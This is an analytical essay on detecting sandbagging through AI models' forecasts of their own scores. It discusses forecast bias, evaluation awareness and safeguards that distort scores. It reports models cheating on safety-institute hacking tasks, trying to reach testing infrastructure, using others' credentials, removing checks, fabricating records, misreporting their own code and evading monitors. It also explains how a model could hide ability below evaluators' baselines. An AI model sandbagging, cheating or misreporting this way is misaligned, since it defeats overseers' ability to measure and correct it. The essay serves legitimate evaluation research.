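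If models that underestimate their own ability also did so in their forecasts, the effect could be large. Mowshowitz estimates that a five-point rise on Anthropic's version of the index roughly doubles the chance of success on a given task. A chance above 50% cannot double, so doubling the odds makes more sense for easier tasks. A model that solves 70% of a test has odds of 7 to 3. If it underestimated its index score by five points, it would expect odds of 7 to 6 and forecast 54%. If it underestimated by ten points, it would forecast 37%. If it then tried its best, it would beat these forecasts by 16 and 33 percentage points.

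An evaluator who still used a baseline from overconfident models after such a shift would miss a lot of sandbagging. If honest models' gaps averaged −15 points, a model that sandbagged by 20 points would average +5 and look almost perfectly calibrated.

An evaluator who is used to overconfident models will want to know why a model forecasts 50% when other benchmarks suggest it can score 70%. If honest models routinely made forecasts that low, a sandbagging model could do the same without standing out.

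The similarity between Fable's and Haiku's forecasts may be the larger problem. If both forecast 50% on a test where Haiku can score 45% and Fable can score 80%, Fable could hide 30 points of ability and still match its honest forecast. The strongest models, which evaluators worry about most, could hide the most ability this way.

### Bias that depends on the developer and the wording

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, add to the evidence that one correction won't suit every model. They gave 16 models from eight developers 60 short scenarios, such as a person taking an exam. Each model estimated the probability of success and, in a separate question, the probability of failure. The two estimates should add up to 100. The researchers measure the error as

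skew = success estimate − (100 − failure estimate),

and call a positive average optimistic. Fourteen models had averages between +4.2 and +16.6, with GPT-5.4 at +10.0. Only Claude Opus 4.6, at −5.1, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, at −7.7, were below zero. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 was at +6.1.

The skew is the sum of a model's estimates for success and failure, minus 100, so "optimistic" is too strong a word for what it measures. A model that puts success at 70% and failure at 45% has a skew of +15, whichever of the two it exaggerated. If the true chance of success is 55% and a model answers 70% for success and 30% for failure, it is too optimistic, but its skew is zero. The results are equally consistent with models that overstate whichever outcome the question names.

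Either way, the wording of the question could change a self-forecast. A model with a skew of +10 might predict that it will solve 70% of the tasks but, when asked about failures, predict that it will fail 40%, which implies solving only 60%. A model like Sonnet 4.6 would instead imply a higher success rate when asked about failures. Evaluators can reduce this problem by asking the two questions in separate conversations and averaging the implied success rates, which gives 65% in the first example.

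Cho and Koshiyama attribute 35% of the variation in skew to the model, 24% to the individual scenario and less than 4% to the subject area. That is mildly encouraging for evaluators who want to measure a model's bias on harmless tasks and correct for it on dangerous ones. However, the study covered everyday subject areas such as business and health, and its scenarios were about other people's success, not the model's.

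A correction may not work for the next release. The researchers compared 11 models before and after the training that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant. The skew fell in all five Qwen pairs and rose in all four Llama pairs, by between 15 and 41 points. A developer that changes this training could therefore shift a model's forecasts in either direction, and the evaluator would have to measure the usual gap again.

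When a scenario stated the probability, every model repeated it and the skew disappeared. An evaluator could likewise improve a model's forecast by telling it its past scores, but if the model only repeats those scores, the forecast gives the evaluator no new information.

### How developers look for sandbagging now

Anthropic reports on sandbagging as part of its wider assessment of a model's behavior. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, an earlier review by Mowshowitz, the company found "very little sandbagging" in Mythos 5.1 and listed this among the model's improvements over Mythos 5.

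Much of the assessment is an automated audit in which one AI model talks to the model under test and another grades the conversation. Mowshowitz objects that Claude Mythos 5 filled both roles, so the audit could miss whatever that model overlooks. He also points out that Anthropic trained a version of Opus that cheated for reward, and that this version still passed the automated assessment and its overall score improved slightly. Passing such an audit is therefore weak evidence that a model never sandbags.

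Anthropic lists very long tasks and impossible tasks among the audit's blind spots. A model can fail a very long task in many plausible ways, and impossible tasks make it harder for a model to hit a chosen score.

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report sets out a broader argument about the danger from misaligned models, and later system cards list what has changed. Anthropic now rates this risk as "low", up from "very low". In its reviews of Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Anthropic found that each new model was better at acting covertly, though not by enough to change the conclusion.

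Some of those findings affect how an evaluator would follow up a suspicious gap between predicted and actual scores. Mythos 5.1 could control the contents of its written reasoning more reliably than earlier models and was better at carrying out a hidden side task without alerting a monitor. On LinuxArena, one of the tests of hidden side tasks, it scored 22% without written reasoning and 14% with it, both higher than any earlier Claude model. Reading the transcripts of surprising failures is still worthwhile, but the absence of a written plan to fail is becoming weaker evidence that the model didn't fail on purpose.

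The most serious thresholds may have no test score for a model to predict. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's decisions about advanced biological and AI research capabilities have gradually come to rely less on formal tests and more on expert judgement, because the models keep reaching the top of the tests. The biological assessment now includes expert surveys and trials that measure how much the model helps people. A model could predict how an expert will rate its work, but the ratings would add another source of error to the gap between predicted and actual results.

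Cybersecurity tests still produce usable scores. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. Mythos 5.2 could therefore have hidden at most about 10 points on that test. It solved 341 of 869 tasks on ExploitGym, a harder set, which leaves much more room for hidden ability, though an unknown number of the unsolved tasks are impossible.

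Because scores have risen steadily from one release to the next, evaluators can also expect a new model to score at least roughly as well as its predecessor. This would miss a model that hides only its improvement, since that model would look like a disappointing upgrade. The comparison is also harder when the versions differ for other reasons. METR's testers received an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Mowshowitz thinks it plausible that Anthropic weakened the released model on purpose to stay below a threshold, but his only evidence is the difference itself. If the early version had forecast its research scores, the released version would have fallen short of that forecast without any sandbagging.

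OpenAI's methods also focus on conduct. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes three: fixed sets of test tasks, observation during training and use, and auditing agents that use a large amount of computing power to search for faults. The auditing agents found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress, and fabricated records. A developer could ask a model to predict its score on the fixed tests without changing anything else. It could also have auditing agents ask the model about its abilities in many contexts and look for inconsistent answers.

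### Cheating

Some models gain points by cheating. The AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models hacking tasks in which they have to find a hidden string of text within set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as breaking those rules or going outside the task's scope to reach the goal by an unintended route. Common methods included searching the internet for solutions and attacking systems that were not the target. An automated monitor reviewed each run but may have missed some attempts, so AISI treats the cheating rates as minimums.

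The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports how often each of the five models tried to cheat. GPT-5.4 did so in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

Undetected cheating lowers the forecast gap. If every cheating attempt by GPT-5.4 had succeeded on a task it would otherwise have failed, its score would have been about 14 points too high. A model could then hide about 14 points of ability on other tasks and still match an honest forecast.

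The effect on AISI's published scores should be much smaller. Its staff read transcripts by hand before publishing, and as far as they know, no model has got away with cheating in those results. This extra work can delay an evaluation. AISI also reports that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Counting every cheating run as a failure can create the opposite error. If the model would have solved half of those 14% of runs honestly, the score is 7 points too low and the forecast gap 7 points too wide. Rerunning the affected tasks with the loophole closed avoids both errors.

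A cheating attempt also gives some evidence that a model is trying to succeed. In one evaluation, AISI accidentally set a task that was impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's testing infrastructure. Failing the task would have widened the forecast gap, but the model was clearly not failing on purpose. This evidence applies only to the run in which the attempt occurred, because a model could still hold back on other tasks.

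AISI also asked models afterwards whether they had taken any prohibited or suspicious actions. The models did not consistently admit to the attempts, and described them as wrong less than half of the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. An evaluator asking for a forecast should therefore state the rules and ask what the model would score within them. Otherwise, a model that regards an online search as fair may honestly forecast a score that depends on searching. If the search is blocked, the model will score below its forecast and appear to be sandbagging.

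### Safeguards and refusals

Developers can also lower a model's score. Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, but Fable has classifiers that block high-risk cybersecurity tasks and most biology research. Help Net Security says that when Fable 5.2 blocks a request, an older model answers it, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. Mowshowitz notes that this made Fable 5.1's performance on cyber tasks look almost exactly like Opus 4.8's.

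An outside tester could easily mistake the effect for sandbagging. Suppose Fable can solve 80% of a hacking test and honestly forecasts 80%, while Opus 4.8 would solve 50%. If the classifiers pass 60% of the tasks to Opus 4.8, the combined score is 62%, which is 18 points below the forecast. Better prompts may not help, because the tasks would still trigger the classifiers.

The classifiers could also block the question that asks for the forecast. Opus 4.8 would then forecast a score for a test that Fable partly takes, and the gap could turn negative. The evaluator needs to know which model produced every answer, including the forecast.

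*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, shows how much these restrictions distorted independent tests of the earlier Fable 5. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model's accuracy fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, which moved it from second place to 94th. This 38-point drop is larger than most of the drops caused by sandbagging that researchers have built into test models.

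The effect was much smaller on a test called Agents' Last Exam. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, and Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of the tasks that went to it. The overall rate of 22.0% implies that only about 15% of the tasks went to the older model. The distortion's size evidently depends on the subject, so an evaluator can't measure it on one test and subtract it from another test's score.

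The article concludes that the safeguards have made it impossible to measure Fable 5's capabilities directly. It adds that bypassing them wouldn't solve the problem, because the resulting score would describe a version the public can't use. Evaluators need the score with safeguards to judge what ordinary users can do, and the score without them to judge the risk from stolen weights or a successful jailbreak. Testing Fable and Mythos on the same tasks would provide both scores, and since the two share an underlying model, the difference between the scores would be an estimate of the safeguards' effect.

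A model's own refusals push the gap in the same direction. If a model declines 20% of the tasks and could have solved 60% of those, its score falls by 12 points. Its forecast will stay the same if the evaluator asked what it could do at full effort.

How often models refuse can change quickly between versions. Mowshowitz reports that in long conversations about biological weapons, the rate of safe responses through Anthropic's API fell from 94% for Fable 5 to 73% for Fable 5.1. A higher score on a test of dangerous capabilities could therefore come from fewer refusals rather than greater skill. Developers can avoid most of this problem by testing a "helpful-only" variant, which they train not to refuse, as Anthropic did when it tested Mythos 5.1 on influence campaigns. The same variant should then predict its own score.

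### Recognising a test

Models increasingly notice when someone is testing them. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic measured this in transcripts from its audit of Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examines each transcript, and a judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this was connected to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

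cheema objects that the system card gives little or no indication of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, either in direction or in size. The objection is a serious one for anyone trying to interpret a score. Suppose awareness affects 43% of the runs in a capability test. If it lowers the success rate in those runs by 20 points, the overall score falls by about 9 points, and if it raises the success rate by 20 points, the overall score rises by the same amount. The 43% figure is compatible with both. It also comes from an audit of conduct, and the rate in capability tests could be quite different.

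Other results suggest that the effect of test awareness varies. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a test of web research and decrypted the answers, which would raise its score. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), awareness seems to have reduced cheating on a task with a tempting shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%.

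Because such runs are expensive, peralice tested only this one added line, the most "telling" of the changes in an earlier post, and calls the results very tentative. They still complicate one of the better tests of intent, in which the evaluator runs the same tasks with and without a statement about the consequences of a high score. If the statement makes the model suspect that its behaviour is being tested, the model may stop taking shortcuts, and its score would fall even though it was trying just as hard. The evaluator therefore has to check both sets of transcripts for cheating before blaming the drop on sandbagging.

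That review needs care, because a model's explanations can mislead the reviewer. When peralice skimmed the runs that an automated grader had marked as cheating, the model's explanations made the grader seem wrong. A closer look showed that the model's code used different numbers from the ones it claimed to use.

OpenAI has published a more direct measurement of how awareness of being tested affects models' behaviour. According to Infobae, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved on a safety test called "Respect warnings" and in similar situations during real programming work. The models heeded warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 points. In 57.0–83.7% of test runs, the models' reasoning included a statement that they were being evaluated, compared with 4.6–23.5% of real cases.

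The models' success seems to have depended more on what they thought the test was measuring than on whether they noticed it was a test. Runs in which the model correctly guessed the purpose succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% when the model instead thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in its input. The researchers caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately and that six models are a small sample. The models also formed these guesses themselves, so whatever made a case misleading might have made it harder in other ways.

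Self-forecasts can have the same problem. A model might think the forecasting conversation tests modesty and the later tasks test caution, and so forecast low and score low for two unrelated reasons. The evaluator could ask the model at the end of each conversation what it thought the conversation was for. The evaluator could then check whether the gap between forecast and actual score differs between runs where the model's two answers matched and runs where they didn't.
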